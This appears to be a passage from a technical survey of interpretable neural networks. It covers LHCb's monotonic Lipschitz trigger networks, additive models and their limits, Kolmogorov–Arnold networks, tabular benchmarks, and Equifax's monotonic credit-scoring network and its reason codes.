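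Stability matters because the detector's alignment and calibration vary while it runs, and the simulation is imperfect. If small shifts in the inputs changed the scores a lot, the share of decays kept would drift, and physicists would have to correct every later measurement for that drift.

### The construction

Kitouni and colleagues start with a network g that satisfies, for any two lists of n inputs x and y,

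|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ λ(|x₁ − y₁| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|)

If only input i changes, by an amount d, then g changes by at most λd. The slope of g in each input therefore lies between −λ and λ. They then add a straight line in each input that should raise the output:

f(x) = g(x) + λ Σ xᵢ, summing over the chosen inputs

The added line has a slope of exactly λ in each chosen input, so

−λ + λ ≤ ∂f/∂xᵢ ≤ λ + λ, which gives 0 ≤ ∂f/∂xᵢ ≤ 2λ

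The output's slope in each chosen input is between 0 and 2λ, so the output never falls when a chosen input rises. In the other inputs, the slope is between −λ and λ. The weights of g can have either sign, unlike those of the sign-constrained networks in the previous section.

The bound on g comes from a cap on its weights. For each input and each hidden unit, the training program adds up the absolute values of the weights leaving it. If the total exceeds λ^(1/m), where m is the number of layers, the program scales those weights down to bring the total to that cap. With λ = 2 and three layers, the cap is 1.26. A change of d in one input then changes the sums in the next layer by at most 1.26d in total, those in the layer after by at most 1.26²d, and the output by at most 1.26³d = 2d. The program rescales after every training step, so the trained network always satisfies the bound.

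The derivation depends on measuring the distance between x and y with the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute changes in the inputs, which lets the slope in each input vary independently. The 2-norm, ordinary straight-line distance, would limit the slopes jointly. With two inputs, the slopes s₁ and s₂ of g would have to satisfy √(s₁² + s₂²) ≤ λ, so they could not both equal −λ. After adding the straight lines, f could never be flat in both inputs at once. If its two slopes were equal, each would be at least about 0.29λ.

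### Why the network sorts its units

f is flat only where g falls at its full permitted rate, so g must be able to reach that rate. ReLU makes this harder because a unit that is switched off passes on no change, which wastes part of the capped weight. Kitouni and colleagues instead use GroupSort, an activation function that Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed in 2019. It sorts the values of a group of units in ascending order, so 3 and −1 become −1 and 3. It keeps every value, and the function bends where two values swap places.

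For example, take the function |x| with λ = 1. Two hidden units compute x/2 and −x/2, which uses up the cap exactly. GroupSort puts −|x|/2 first and |x|/2 second, and output weights of −1 and 1 turn these into |x|. Two ReLU units under the same cap can only produce |x|/2. The same bend gives min(x, 1), the curve that defeated non-negative ReLU networks:

min(x, 1) = (½ − ½|x − 1|) + ½x

The part in brackets is g, with λ = ½, and ½x is the added line.

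GroupSort networks with a slightly different cap can approximate any function that stays within the slope limit. Nobody had proved this for the cap used at LHCb when Kitouni and colleagues wrote their paper, but they had found no function that a deep enough network could not fit.

### How far a measurement error can move the output

In *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3*, Schulte, Delaney and colleagues (2023) tried a range of limits and chose λ = 1.75 for pairs and 2.0 for triples. These values kept many simulated beauty decays while preventing errors within the detector's normal resolution from changing the score significantly. The network takes momenta in GeV/c and most of the χ² values as logarithms.

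If the detector overestimates the smaller impact-parameter χ² of a pair by 5%, its logarithm rises by 0.049. Since this is one of the chosen inputs, f cannot fall, and it rises by at most 2 × 1.75 × 0.049 = 0.17. If a sigmoid converts f into a score between 0 and 1, a pair that should score 0.50 scores at most 0.54.

The protection is weaker when many inputs shift together. If a misalignment raised all nine scaled inputs by 0.05, the limit would be (4 × 3.5 + 5 × 1.75) × 0.05 = 1.14, enough to raise the score from 0.50 to 0.76. The actual change would probably be much smaller, but the mathematics alone doesn't exclude a change this large.

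### Comparison with decision trees and unconstrained networks

In earlier runs, the trigger used boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees of yes-or-no questions. Kitouni and colleagues compared their network with a tree model constrained to be monotonic and an unconstrained network on a simplified task with two inputs. They measured efficiency, the share of wanted decays that the trigger keeps.

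The unconstrained network's efficiency fell at long lifetimes. Both monotonic models, the network and the trees, kept it nearly constant above a few picoseconds but lost a few percent of efficiency averaged over all lifetimes. The trees therefore enforced monotonicity as well as the network did. However, their boundary between accepted and rejected candidates was jagged, while the network's was smooth. A jagged boundary makes efficiency jump at particular momenta and complicates later measurements.

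Kitouni and colleagues also tested a four-input network for the fast stage on 24 types of beauty decay and 17 types of charm decay. Its efficiency was only slightly lower than that of an unconstrained network of the same width and depth. This test favors the unconstrained network because it treats the simulation as perfect and so doesn't measure the benefit of stability. The constrained network has fewer than 1,000 weights and constants, and it ran four times faster than the tree model it replaced.

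The topological networks are larger, with hidden layers of 16, 32, 64 and 32 units. The pair network has about 4,900 weights and constants. Delaney and colleagues tested it on a simulated beauty decay excluded from training. It kept more of the highly displaced candidates than an unconstrained network of the same size and performed about equally on the rest.

Schulte and colleagues put the old trees' overall efficiency in Run 2 at around 80%. For one simulated decay, the new topological networks reached about 80% at high transverse momentum, even with half the planned output rate. The decays, momentum ranges and collision conditions differ, so these figures don't show which method is better or by how much. The *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that the network outperforms the trees.

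The design also works outside physics. In *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023) used a network with only 37 parameters to reach the COMPAS accuracy listed in the previous section's benchmark table.

### Rising inputs do not guarantee rising efficiency

The network receives quantities related to a particle's lifetime but not the lifetime itself, and each monotonicity guarantee applies only when all other inputs stay the same. Longer-lived particles differ in several inputs at once, and some of these are unconstrained, including the one that measures flight distance directly. The score can therefore fall as lifetime increases, which is why Delaney and colleagues saw a small drop in efficiency at the largest displacements.

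Run 3 made the problem worse because the average number of visible collisions per crossing rose from 1.1 to 5.3, as Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues explain in *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* (2026). The reconstruction software sometimes combines tracks from different collisions, which creates a false decay point and an apparently long lifetime. These false candidates dominate the background at long lifetimes, so training also lowers the scores of real long-lived particles.

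Albrecht and colleagues responded by adding to the training loss a penalty that grows when scores depend on lifetime. One version uses distance correlation, which is zero only when two quantities are independent. The other uses moment decomposition, which allows a smooth rise with lifetime and penalises other kinds of dependence. Moment decomposition suits the task better because the trigger must reject most candidates with very short lifetimes. The table gives results for simulated decays of one beauty meson into a D meson and a pion, based on straight lines fitted above 4 picoseconds.

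| Network and penalty | Change in efficiency per extra picosecond (percentage points) | Fitted efficiency at 6 picoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, no penalty | −2.5 ± 0.4 | 56% |
| Pairs, distance correlation | −1.3 ± 0.5 | 55% |
| Pairs, moment decomposition | −1.1 ± 0.2 | 59% |
| Triples, no penalty | −2.2 ± 0.3 | 60% |
| Triples, distance correlation | −0.9 ± 0.1 | 60% |
| Triples, moment decomposition | −0.7 ± 0.6 | 63% |

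Moment decomposition removed more than half of the decline for both networks. According to Dziurda, Bertolin and colleagues (2026), LHCb has implemented both methods in its trigger. Unlike the monotonicity and slope limits, the weaker dependence on lifetime is not guaranteed.

### Results from real data

Efficiency is difficult to measure in real collisions because nobody knows how many wanted decays the trigger discarded. *A framework and implementation for data-driven trigger efficiency estimation at LHCb* (2025) describes how to estimate it using decays from crossings that the trigger would have kept because of other particles. Physicists count how many of these decays the trigger would also have selected because of the decay itself. If it selects 600 of 1,000 such decays, the efficiency is about 60%.

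In *Data-driven efficiencies of the LHCb High-Level Trigger in Run 3*, Albrecht, Gooding and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the fast stage and found efficiency well above that of Run 2, especially at low momentum for decays into electrons or hadrons. LHCb (2025) reports that efficiency for hadronic decays more than doubled. Both attribute the gains to system-wide changes: the removal of an earlier hardware stage and the move to tracking particles on graphics processors at the full collision rate. The gains are therefore not evidence that the monotonic network improved efficiency. The comparisons of the topological networks by decay type and lifetime all come from simulation.

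The software does run fast enough on real data. Scarabotto (2024), in *Performance of the LHCb heterogeneous software trigger*, reports that the slower stage, which includes the topological networks, processed 900,000 crossings a second, above the required 500,000.

### Guarantees without a readable function

Delaney defines interpretability for this task as the ability to build in expectations from physics, such as a preference for higher momentum. This is the weakest of the four meanings described earlier. For a pair of tracks, physicists know that raising the smaller transverse momentum by 1 GeV/c, with the other inputs fixed, raises f by 0 to 3.5. They can't tell from the guarantee where in that range the effect lies, or how it depends on the other eight inputs. Kitouni and colleagues could plot the whole function for models with two inputs and see which candidates each model rejected,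 but no single plot can do this for nine inputs.

The constraints don't force the function to be simple either. Nolte and colleagues replaced the labels in CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with random ones. They then trained networks with limited Lipschitz constants and 1,024 units per layer on these images, and the networks memorised every label. Limiting the Lipschitz constant restricts how quickly the output changes as the input changes, but the function can still be very complicated when the training examples are far enough apart.

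For LHCb, the network's main advantage over monotonic trees was its slope limit, though it also had a smooth boundary and faster processing. These are substantial benefits for software whose decisions are irreversible, and they seem to have come with little loss of efficiency. But physicists still had to run simulated decays through the trigger to find out how much efficiency it was losing at long lifetimes, because they couldn't determine this from the guarantees or the weights.

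## Networks that give each input its own curve

No single plot can show a function of nine inputs, but nine plots can show all of an additive model with nine inputs. The full form of such a model is

g(prediction) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … 

Here β is the constant intercept, and each f is the shape function of one input. The link function g relates the prediction to the sum. A model of house prices can use the sum directly as the predicted price. A model of a probability p usually sets the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), equal to the sum, which keeps p between 0 and 1.

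Statisticians have fitted generalized additive models (GAMs) since the 1980s, at first with smooth curves called splines. Linear regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line (*Interpretable Machine Learning*). By 2012, when *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* compared the fitting methods, researchers were also building the curves from small decision trees, which can capture abrupt changes in the data.

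### One small network per input

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, learned each curve with a neural network instead. Each input has its own network, and the model adds up the networks' outputs. Training adjusts all the networks together to reduce a single loss.

In one design, each input's network had three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units and about 6,400 weights and constants. A model with 20 inputs would have about 128,000. Its size doesn't make it harder to read, because a computer can run each one-input network at every value, plot the results and discard the network. The 20 plots and the intercept are then the complete model.

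Ordinary ReLU networks tend to learn smooth curves, even where medical data has sharp jumps. Agarwal and colleagues therefore designed a hidden unit that multiplies its input by e^w instead of w. Raising w from 4 to 6 increases the slope from 55 to 403, so training can produce a steep jump with a small change in w. They tested the unit on synthetic data in which the probability of a positive outcome changed at random between 100 neighbouring points. A network of 1,024 ordinary units smoothed over the changes, while one with the new units followed them much more closely.

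On intensive-care records, however, both kinds of unit predicted deaths about equally well, though the new units produced much more jagged curves. Accuracy alone therefore could not show which curves were right. Agarwal and colleagues deal with this partly by training several models and drawing their curves on one plot, with shading to show how much data there is at each value. Where the curves spread apart or the data is thin, there is little reason to trust the shape.

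### Reading a three-input model

Suppose an additive model predicts whether a hospital patient will die within a month, using age, systolic blood pressure and diabetes. The intercept is −2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 10%. The table lists some points on the three shape functions.

| Age | Contribution | Blood pressure | Contribution | Diabetes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
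| 40 | −0.9 | 100 | +0.6 | No | −0.1 |
| 55 | 0.0 | 120 | −0.3 | Yes | +0.4 |
| 70 | +0.8 | 180 | +0.9 | | |

For a 70-year-old with diabetes and a blood pressure of 180, the sum is −2.2 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.4 = −0.1, which corresponds to a probability of 48%. High blood pressure contributes the most, at 0.9. The blood pressure curve falls and then rises, which a single weight could not express. A designer who knows the direction of an input's effect can require that input's curve to be monotonic, as some lenders do.

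Lowering the blood pressure input from 180 to 120 subtracts 1.2 from the sum, which is the log-odds, for every patient. But the change in probability depends on the other inputs. The probability falls from 48% to 21% for the 70-year-old, and from 9% to 3% for a 40-year-old without diabetes.

### What a sum of curves cannot express

An additive model cannot represent the product x₁x₂. Let each input be 0 or 1, so that the product is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Every additive function F satisfies

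F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(0,0) = 0

because each curve's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For the product, the same calculation gives 1. The errors at the four points must make up this difference, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. The function 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.25 achieves this limit.

The fit is worse if the inputs are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1. The product x₁x₂ then averages zero at every value of x₁ and every value of x₂, so the best curves are both flat and the model explains none of the product's variation.

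Sometimes a different link function solves the problem. When both inputs are positive, log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂, so an additive model with a logarithmic link fits the product exactly. But a model has only one link function, which may not suit every input.

The more general fix is to add terms that depend on two inputs, f₁₂(x₁, x₂). Each term is a surface, usually drawn as a heatmap, and can take any shape, including a product. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) includes a test on artificial data with the target x₁² + log|x₂| · sin(πx₃/2). A model with one curve per input explained 53% of the variation, and one with pairwise terms explained 97%.

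An additive model with pairwise terms is often called a GA²M. The main designs differ in how they choose the pairs:

- The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from small decision trees. It calculates the model's current errors, fits a tree to them using one input, adds a fraction of the result to that input's curve and moves on to the next input. After many rounds, it ranks the possible pairs by how much each would reduce the remaining error and adds the best ones.
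- GAMI-Net trains a separate neural network for each curve and surface. It considers a pair only if at least one of the two inputs already has a curve in the model.
- NODE-GA²M, the pairwise version of NODE-GAM, uses decision trees with softened yes-or-no questions, so that it can train them like a neural network. Each tree can use at most two inputs.

### How many plots a reader must inspect

With 20 inputs, there are 20 curves and 190 possible pairs, though models include only some of the pairs. Across the 24 real datasets in the same 2026 paper, EBMs with pairwise terms averaged 14.3 surfaces for regression tasks and 15.2 for classification, in addition to one curve per input.

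The effect of a single input is then spread over several plots. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour appeared in one curve and seven surfaces. To find how the prediction changes from 8 to 10 a.m. on a working day, a reader would have to combine all eight. The change depends on the other inputs, and for 90% of working-day records it was a drop of 257 to 430 rentals. There is also no unique way to divide a surface's contribution between its two inputs.

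The paper proposes a compromise called CALM, which gives an input several curves and a simple rule for choosing among them. For bicycle rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off, so the change between 8 and 10 is −353 on every working day and +134 on every day off. When the hour passes a threshold that selects another input's curve, the prediction also jumps by an amount that the hour's curves don't show. CALM added about eight curves per dataset to a plain additive model, compared with the EBMs' 14 or 15 surfaces. It was less accurate than the EBMs with pairwise terms on 11 of the 24 datasets and more accurate on one.

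### The pneumonia patients with asthma

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described the best-known error found in a readable medical model. In the 1990s, a US project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a method that learned readable rules produced a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death.

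The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk of death. The project chose logistic regression over the neural networks because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned.

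Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with pairwise terms on records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. Its plots directly showed the asthma effect and similar effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. Doctors could recognise the problem because they could see each term and knew how hospitals treated such patients.

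An additive model also makes the error easy to correct, because a developer can delete or redraw one term without changing the others. Removing asthma from the data before training would be less reliable, because the curve for a related input, such as inhaler use, could absorb much of the same effect.

### Accuracy, from 2020 to 2026

The early results for neural additive models are now mainly of historical interest. Agarwal and colleagues compared their model with EBMs, XGBoost (boosted trees) and ordinary neural networks. On California house prices, the typical errors were $56,200 for the neural additive model, $55,700 for the EBM, $53,200 for XGBoost, $49,200 for the ordinary network and $72,800 for linear regression. The neural additive model's error was 14% larger than the ordinary network's on house prices, but only 5% larger on credit scores. Location may explain part of the difference,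 because separate curves for longitude and latitude cannot single out a city.

*Exploring the Balance between Interpretability and Performance* (Mariotti, Alonso and Gatt, 2023) introduced a constrainable neural additive model. Its training can start from the curves of a trained EBM and then adjust them under penalties that the designer chooses. In a comparison with 12 models across 56 datasets, it was on the Pareto frontier on average, though a model on the frontier can still be less accurate than a black box.

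Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced a larger and more recent benchmark in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, then ran 16 types of model with up to 200 random settings each. They rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess. A model with a 400-point lead is expected to win on about 10 out of 11 datasets. The scale is set so that an untuned random forest, which averages many decision trees, scores 1,000.

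The table combines their results with a copy of the leaderboard from June 2026 in Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*. All models except TabPFN-3 are tuned and ensembled, meaning the final prediction combines several versions of the model. The middle column shows how much lower the best model's error was than the listed model's, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Elo, 2025 | Gap to the best error, 2025 | Elo, June 2026 |
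|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | – | – | 1673 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 6.4% | 1513 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 8.3% | 1433 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1446 | 9.1% | 1375 |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% | 1272 |
| Random forest | 1201 | 14.9% | 1171 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 30.6% | 962 |

The 2025 ratings imply that LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets, but Elo ratings don't measure the size of those wins. The middle column suggests that switching from the EBM to LightGBM would reduce the error by only about 7% on average, while switching from linear regression to the EBM would reduce it by nearly 20%.

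Much of LightGBM's lead came from tuning and ensembling. With default settings, the EBM had 1,202 points and LightGBM 1,206. Ensembling can also make an additive model harder to interpret. Averaging the predictions of several additive price models gives another additive model, but averaging the probabilities from several additive classifiers generally doesn't, because their curves add up on the log-odds scale. So the EBM's best classification results may not correspond to any single set of plots.

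Since then, foundation models for tables have raised the standard. TabPFN-3, a transformer that Prior Labs trained on artificial datasets, takes a new dataset's training rows together with the rows to predict, and makes its predictions in one pass without adjusting any weights. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that one such pass outperformed every other model on TabArena, including tuned ensembles. The model's lead of 401 points over the EBM implies that it would win on about 10 datasets out of 11.

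Foundation models may not keep their lead on every kind of data. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets and found that open-source foundation models did well with up to 100,000 training rows. Tuned traditional methods beat them on larger datasets and on grouped data, such as several records from each patient. Prior Labs, however, reports that on datasets of up to a million rows it beat boosted trees that had been tuned for eight hours.

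Additive models do better in some comparisons. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, used TabPFN to choose the interaction terms for an EBM. They hid different combinations of inputs from TabPFN, estimated which inputs affected its predictions jointly, and gave the EBM the combinations that came up most often. On regression datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and 10 inputs, they ranked six models from best to worst by average error. TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63, the EBM with four added terms 2.26, and XGBoost 3.30. Small datasets suit simple models, and four terms are few enough to inspect, although some may involve three inputs, which is too many for one heatmap.

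How much accuracy a model loses by leaving out all interactions depends on the task. In the 24-dataset comparison that included CALM, XGBoost beat a plain additive model on 12 of 14 regression datasets but on only 5 of 10 classification datasets. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) describes neural additive models as better than classical GAMs but often worse than XGBoost. As of 2026, using one curve per input usually loses a moderate amount of accuracy compared with boosted trees and more compared with the best foundation models.

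### Different curves, same predictions

The plots describe exactly how an additive model makes its predictions, but another model with very different plots may predict equally well. Suppose the true relationship is y = x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. The curves f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = 0 fit perfectly, and so do f₁ = 3x₁ and f₂ = −2x₂. x₂ looks irrelevant in the first model but appears to lower y strongly in the second. The models also give different predictions for new cases in which x₁ and x₂ differ. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 3.

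This problem is called concurvity, and it can occur even when the inputs are uncorrelated. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) drew x₁ from a bell curve centred on zero, set x₂ = |x₁| and made x₂ the target. The correlation between the inputs is zero, but a model can predict the target from |x₁|, x₂ or any mixture of them. In the neural additive model they trained, the contributions of the two inputs had a correlation of 0.92.

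Siems and colleagues also trained 60 neural additive models on the California housing data, changing only the random starting weights. The importance of related inputs, such as the total number of bedrooms and the number of households, varied considerably between models. The contributions of households and population were both large but mostly cancelled each other out. Someone looking at only one of those curves would have overestimated that input's effect on the prediction.

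Their remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss equal to the average absolute correlation between the contributions of each pair of inputs. On the housing data, the penalty reduced this average from about 0.2 to 0.05 and made the inputs' importance more consistent. The curves for households and population shrank, while the curve for income, which is mostly unrelated to the other inputs, hardly changed. The typical prediction error rose by about 10%, from $58,000 to $64,000.

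The penalty makes the curves easier to read, but not necessarily true. When two inputs were identical, it made the model rely on only one of them, but which one depended on the random start. When the correlation was 0.9, the model more often relied on the input that determined the target. No penalty can recover information that the data doesn't contain, so a flat curve for one of two closely related medical measurements doesn't show that the measurement is medically irrelevant. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) points out that post-hoc additive explanations of a black box are not unique either when their components are correlated.

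### Whether people can read the plots

In CALM's user study, 25 people answered questions about how the hour affected predicted bicycle rentals. They answered 54% correctly with CALM's curves and 34% with the main curve and heatmaps of a pairwise model. Among the 13 who rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning, accuracy was higher with CALM's curves, at 65%, but not with the pairwise model's plots, at 31%.

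The study was small, and the order in which participants saw the two models was not balanced, so practice could explain part of the difference. It covered only one input and did not test a plain additive model. Even so, a score of 34% gives little reason to think that people can use pairwise models as intended. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* also cites earlier studies in which clinicians and data scientists misread plots from additive models, and in which plots took more effort to read as the number of curves and bends increased.

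### Networks made of many layers of curves

A single sum of curves cannot represent x₁x₂, but two layers of curves can:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The first layer uses straight lines to form the sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The second applies a parabola to each and adds the results. Kolmogorov and Arnold proved in the 1950s that two layers of one-input functions, with 2n + 1 sums in between, are enough to represent any continuous function of n inputs on a bounded region. However, the functions the theorem requires can be extremely irregular.

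Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, are loosely based on this theorem. A team led by Ziming Liu introduced the modern version in 2024. As *A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data* (2024) explains, each connection has a learned curve instead of a weight, the units only add up the results, and designers can stack any number of layers. A neural additive model has the same structure as a KAN with one layer and one output.

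*Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Low-Data Regimes* (2024) shows that KANs are essentially ordinary networks with more flexible activation functions. A fair comparison therefore has to give both networks the same number of parameters and, ideally, give the ordinary network adjustable activation functions too.

*KAN or MLP* (2024) compared KANs with ordinary networks, matching both the number of parameters and the amount of computing. The ordinary networks were generally more accurate on tabular data, images, text and sound, while KANs were better at fitting mathematical formulas. Giving the ordinary networks the same kind of curves, called B-splines, removed the KANs' advantage on formulas. In *On Training of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Sohail (2024) was more favourable to KANs, finding them an effective alternative on data with many inputs and somewhat more parameter-efficient, but less stable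 to train.

Results in science and engineering are also mixed. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best ordinary network was slightly but consistently more accurate than the best KAN, though the KAN was much smaller and trained much faster. For networks that solve differential equations, *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports that careful comparisons often contradict one another, partly because the best type of curve depends on the equation.

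These accuracy results do not show that people can understand a KAN. Liu's team showed small networks whose curves resembled familiar functions, such as squares and sines, so a person could replace the network with a formula. This becomes much harder as networks grow. A two-layer KAN with 10 inputs and 21 intermediate sums has 231 curves, and a single input can affect the output through 42 of them. Anyone can plot the second-layer curves, but each curve's horizontal axis shows a sum of transformed inputs, and that sum has no name and may have no meaning outside the network.

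## A monotonic neural network for credit scores

A US lender that refuses someone credit has to explain why, though it doesn't have to show applicants its scoring model. Equifax, one of the three main US credit bureaus, developed a neural network called NeuroDecision with this requirement in mind. Because its inputs interact, the network can't be described with one plot per input, as an additive model can. But the score is monotonic in every input, which makes it easy to calculate how many points a particular applicant loses on each one.

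### The duty to give reasons

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must state its specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. When a credit score is disclosed, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a list of the key factors that lowered it, in order of their effect, with a limit of four factors plus credit inquiries (McBurnett and Turner, *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts*, 2019). If a consumer report contributed to a refusal, the lender must also name the company that supplied it (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

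The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, addressed machine learning in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It said that lenders must give accurate and specific reasons however complex their algorithms are. According to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, this applied even when another company supplied the model.

The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the sample forms for refusals and dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that the withdrawals were not necessarily final. The circulars only interpreted the law, so the duty to give reasons still applies in late 2026. Neither the Act nor Regulation B exempts complex models. But lenders no longer have official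 guidance on how the duty applies to such models, and the bureau has said it will not prioritise action against companies that depart from the withdrawn documents.

Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes an October lawsuit over three protections in Regulation B that the CFPB had removed or narrowed. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires banks to give customers more than a list of reasons for a refusal. Banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*).

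### Removing negative paths

NeuroDecision is a network of logistic units, whose S-shaped activation function always rises. Its inputs, called attributes, describe a person's credit history. Developers first reverse some of them so that a higher value should always mean a better score.

Turner, Jordan and Joshua (2020), in *Machine-learning techniques for monotonic neural networks*, an Equifax patent, apply the constraint to paths rather than to single weights. A path runs from an input through one unit in each hidden layer to the output. With two hidden layers, the output's slope in input i is a sum over all such paths:

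∂f/∂xᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ · wⱼₖ · wₖ · (slopes of the activation functions on the path)

The activation slopes are always positive, so if no path has a negative product of weights, the sum can't be negative and the score never falls when the input rises.

The sign rule described earlier requires every weight to be non-negative. The path rule allows negative weights in pairs, such as −2 into a unit and −3 out of it. With logistic units, though, this adds no new functions. The logistic curve σ satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so

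−3σ(−2x) = 3σ(2x) − 3

and a positive pair of weights does the same job once the constant is adjusted. The two rules differ mainly in how training satisfies them.

Turner and colleagues add a penalty to the loss that depends on the lowest path product. If that product is zero or higher, all the others are too. Because the minimum changes abruptly when a different path becomes the lowest, they use a smooth approximation called LogSumExp. For path products p and a scaling factor C, its usual form is

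(1/C) · log Σ e^(−Cp)

For example, with products of 2, 0.5 and −0.3 and C = 10, this gives 0.30, the size of the violation.

The penalty's weight, λ, starts at a random value. After training, the program lowers λ if the ordinary loss is too high, or raises it if any path is still negative, and trains again. It can repeat this procedure from several starting points and keep the network with the lowest loss among those with no negative paths.

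Although training uses a penalty, the accepted network is guaranteed to be monotonic for every input. The method resembles the certified networks of Liu and colleagues, but multiplying weights takes much less computation than running a mixed-integer solver. It is also stricter, because it rejects a network with a negative path even if positive paths always outweigh it.

Some attributes don't have a single direction. In Equifax's *Explainable AI in Practice*, which describes tests on UK data, the default rate is lowest among people who use about 10% of their credit card limit. Equifax replaces this attribute, u, with two:

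min(u, 10) and max(u, 10)

The score can rise with some features and fall with others. For categories with no natural order, such as renting or living with parents, a logistic regression supplies the order. Because the data determines some of the directions, a monotonic score can still treat people in ways common sense wouldn't suggest.

### Reasons as points lost

To find the reasons for a low score, Equifax compares each attribute with its best possible value while keeping the others fixed:

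points lost on i = f(x₁, …, xᵢ*, …, xₙ) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ)

Here xᵢ* is the value that gives the highest score. The attributes with the largest losses become the applicant's reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "number of collections" (debts passed to a collector).

In logistic regression, the loss on the log-odds scale is βᵢ(xᵢ* − xᵢ), where βᵢ is the attribute's weight. In an unconstrained network, the best value of one attribute can lie anywhere in its range and can depend on all the others, so a program would have to search for it separately for each applicant. In a monotonic network, the best value is always at one end of the range, so a network with 30 attributes needs only 31 evaluations per applicant, one for the actual score and one for each attribute at its best value.

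For example, let the score be f = a + b + ab, where a and b range from 0 to 1. An applicant with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.8.

| Change | New score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a to 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Raise b to 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Raise both to 1 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The first reason is a and the second is b. Their separate losses add up to 1.8, but the full shortfall is 2.2. The remaining 0.4, which equals (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.5), comes from the interaction between a and b, so the applicant gains it only by improving both attributes.

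Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, split this remainder by averaging each attribute's gain over the possible orders of the changes. If a improves first, it gains 1.2 and b then gains 1.0. If b improves first, it gains 0.6 and a then gains 1.6. The averages are 1.4 for a and 0.8 for b, which total 2.2. With two attributes, each gets half of the interaction, so the ranking stays the same, but with three or more, the two methods can rank the reasons differently.

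In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues stress that the starting point for Shapley values matters. When the values are measured from the average score, some are positive and some are negative. They explain how an applicant compares with others, but not clearly why the lender refused the applicant. When the values are measured from the best score, those for a monotonic network are all zero or negative, and they can serve as reasons for the refusal.

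McBurnett and colleagues also conclude that consumers who act on the reasons will always improve their scores. That is too strong, because one action can change several attributes. For example, paying off and closing an old card may reduce the number of accounts with a balance but also lower the average age of the consumer's accounts.

### How often the reasons differ

Equifax's own staff carried out the comparisons in this part and the next. A lender could score applicants with a neural network and take the reasons for their scores from a simpler model. McBurnett and colleagues tested this on a sample of US credit files, using a NeuroDecision network and a logistic regression with the same 30 attributes. Among people whom the network scored at 400, the regression's scores ranged from 348 to 563. The top reasons differed in content or order for 95% of people. For one person, bank card utilisation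 was the regression's top reason but was not among the network's top four, so acting on it might not have improved the person's actual score. Rudin describes this problem with using one model to explain another.

In the second comparison, McBurnett and colleagues trained an unconstrained network to predict serious arrears on subprime car loans, using data on 200,000 people and the same 56 attributes as a NeuroDecision network. The unconstrained network's score rose with the total amount past due, because closely related attributes distorted its effect. A notice based on that attribute would have contained useless or harmful advice.

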